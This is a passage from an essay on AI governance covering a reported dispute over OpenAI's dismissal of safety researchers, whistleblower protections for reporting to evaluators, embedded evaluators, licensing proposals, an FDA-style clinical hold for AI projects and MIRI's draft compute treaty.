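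OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to warn people outside the company. OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

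Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect secrets, especially when stolen information could help others build a dangerous model. But the dismissals may discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees see three safety researchers lose their jobs but do not see the evidence. The three wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

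SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the authority to act, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. This gap is odd because evaluators can understand a technical warning faster than most officials. A company could close it by agreeing in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator and by naming someone to settle doubtful cases quickly.

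Amodei wants evaluators who work inside companies with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun to host some. They could notice a change during training instead of reading about it in a report. They would still lack the power to stop a project, and a company that can end the arrangement has some influence over them. Anthropic's rules for its external reviewers partly address this influence by excluding anyone with a financial interest in the company and groups that depend entirely on AI companies' business. Letting evaluators alert a regulator without the company's approval would be a further safeguard.

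### Licences and treaties

Most licensing proposals would give a public body the power that companies now keep for themselves. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed licences for the most capable models and wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learned something new about a model's abilities. The second idea matters more here because a licence granted once, before training, would not account for later discoveries, which is a weakness of any admission decision.

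Amodei's proposed legislation would go beyond disclosure by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. It would also require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough. Anthropic might benefit from such rules, since a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small one. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and they would address its objection to pausing alone.

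In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid developers from releasing an advanced AI system until they had taken part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A daily fine is a better deterrent than California's penalty because it grows for as long as the company remains in violation, though it would still be modest for the largest developers.

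Drug regulation offers a model for halting a project. The US Food and Drug Administration can place a "clinical hold" on a trial at any stage if it finds an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to all of its concerns, the agency has 30 days to answer. An AI regulator with similar rules could act as fast as the Commerce Department did in June, while the developer would know what it had to fix and when to expect an answer. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to judge the developer's response, which is a serious obstacle when the companies employ most of the experts.

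National rules only partly answer Anthropic's main argument, because developers in other countries could continue. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which they could use to send warnings but not orders to stop. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Team Human campaign, which wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

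MIRI published one of the most detailed drafts of such a treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, so even the low-tier project in the earlier example, at 2 × 10^24, would be illegal. To stop better algorithms from undermining the limit, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. That addresses rising risk more directly than any current law, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work, and inspectors would find banned research much harder to detect than a data centre.
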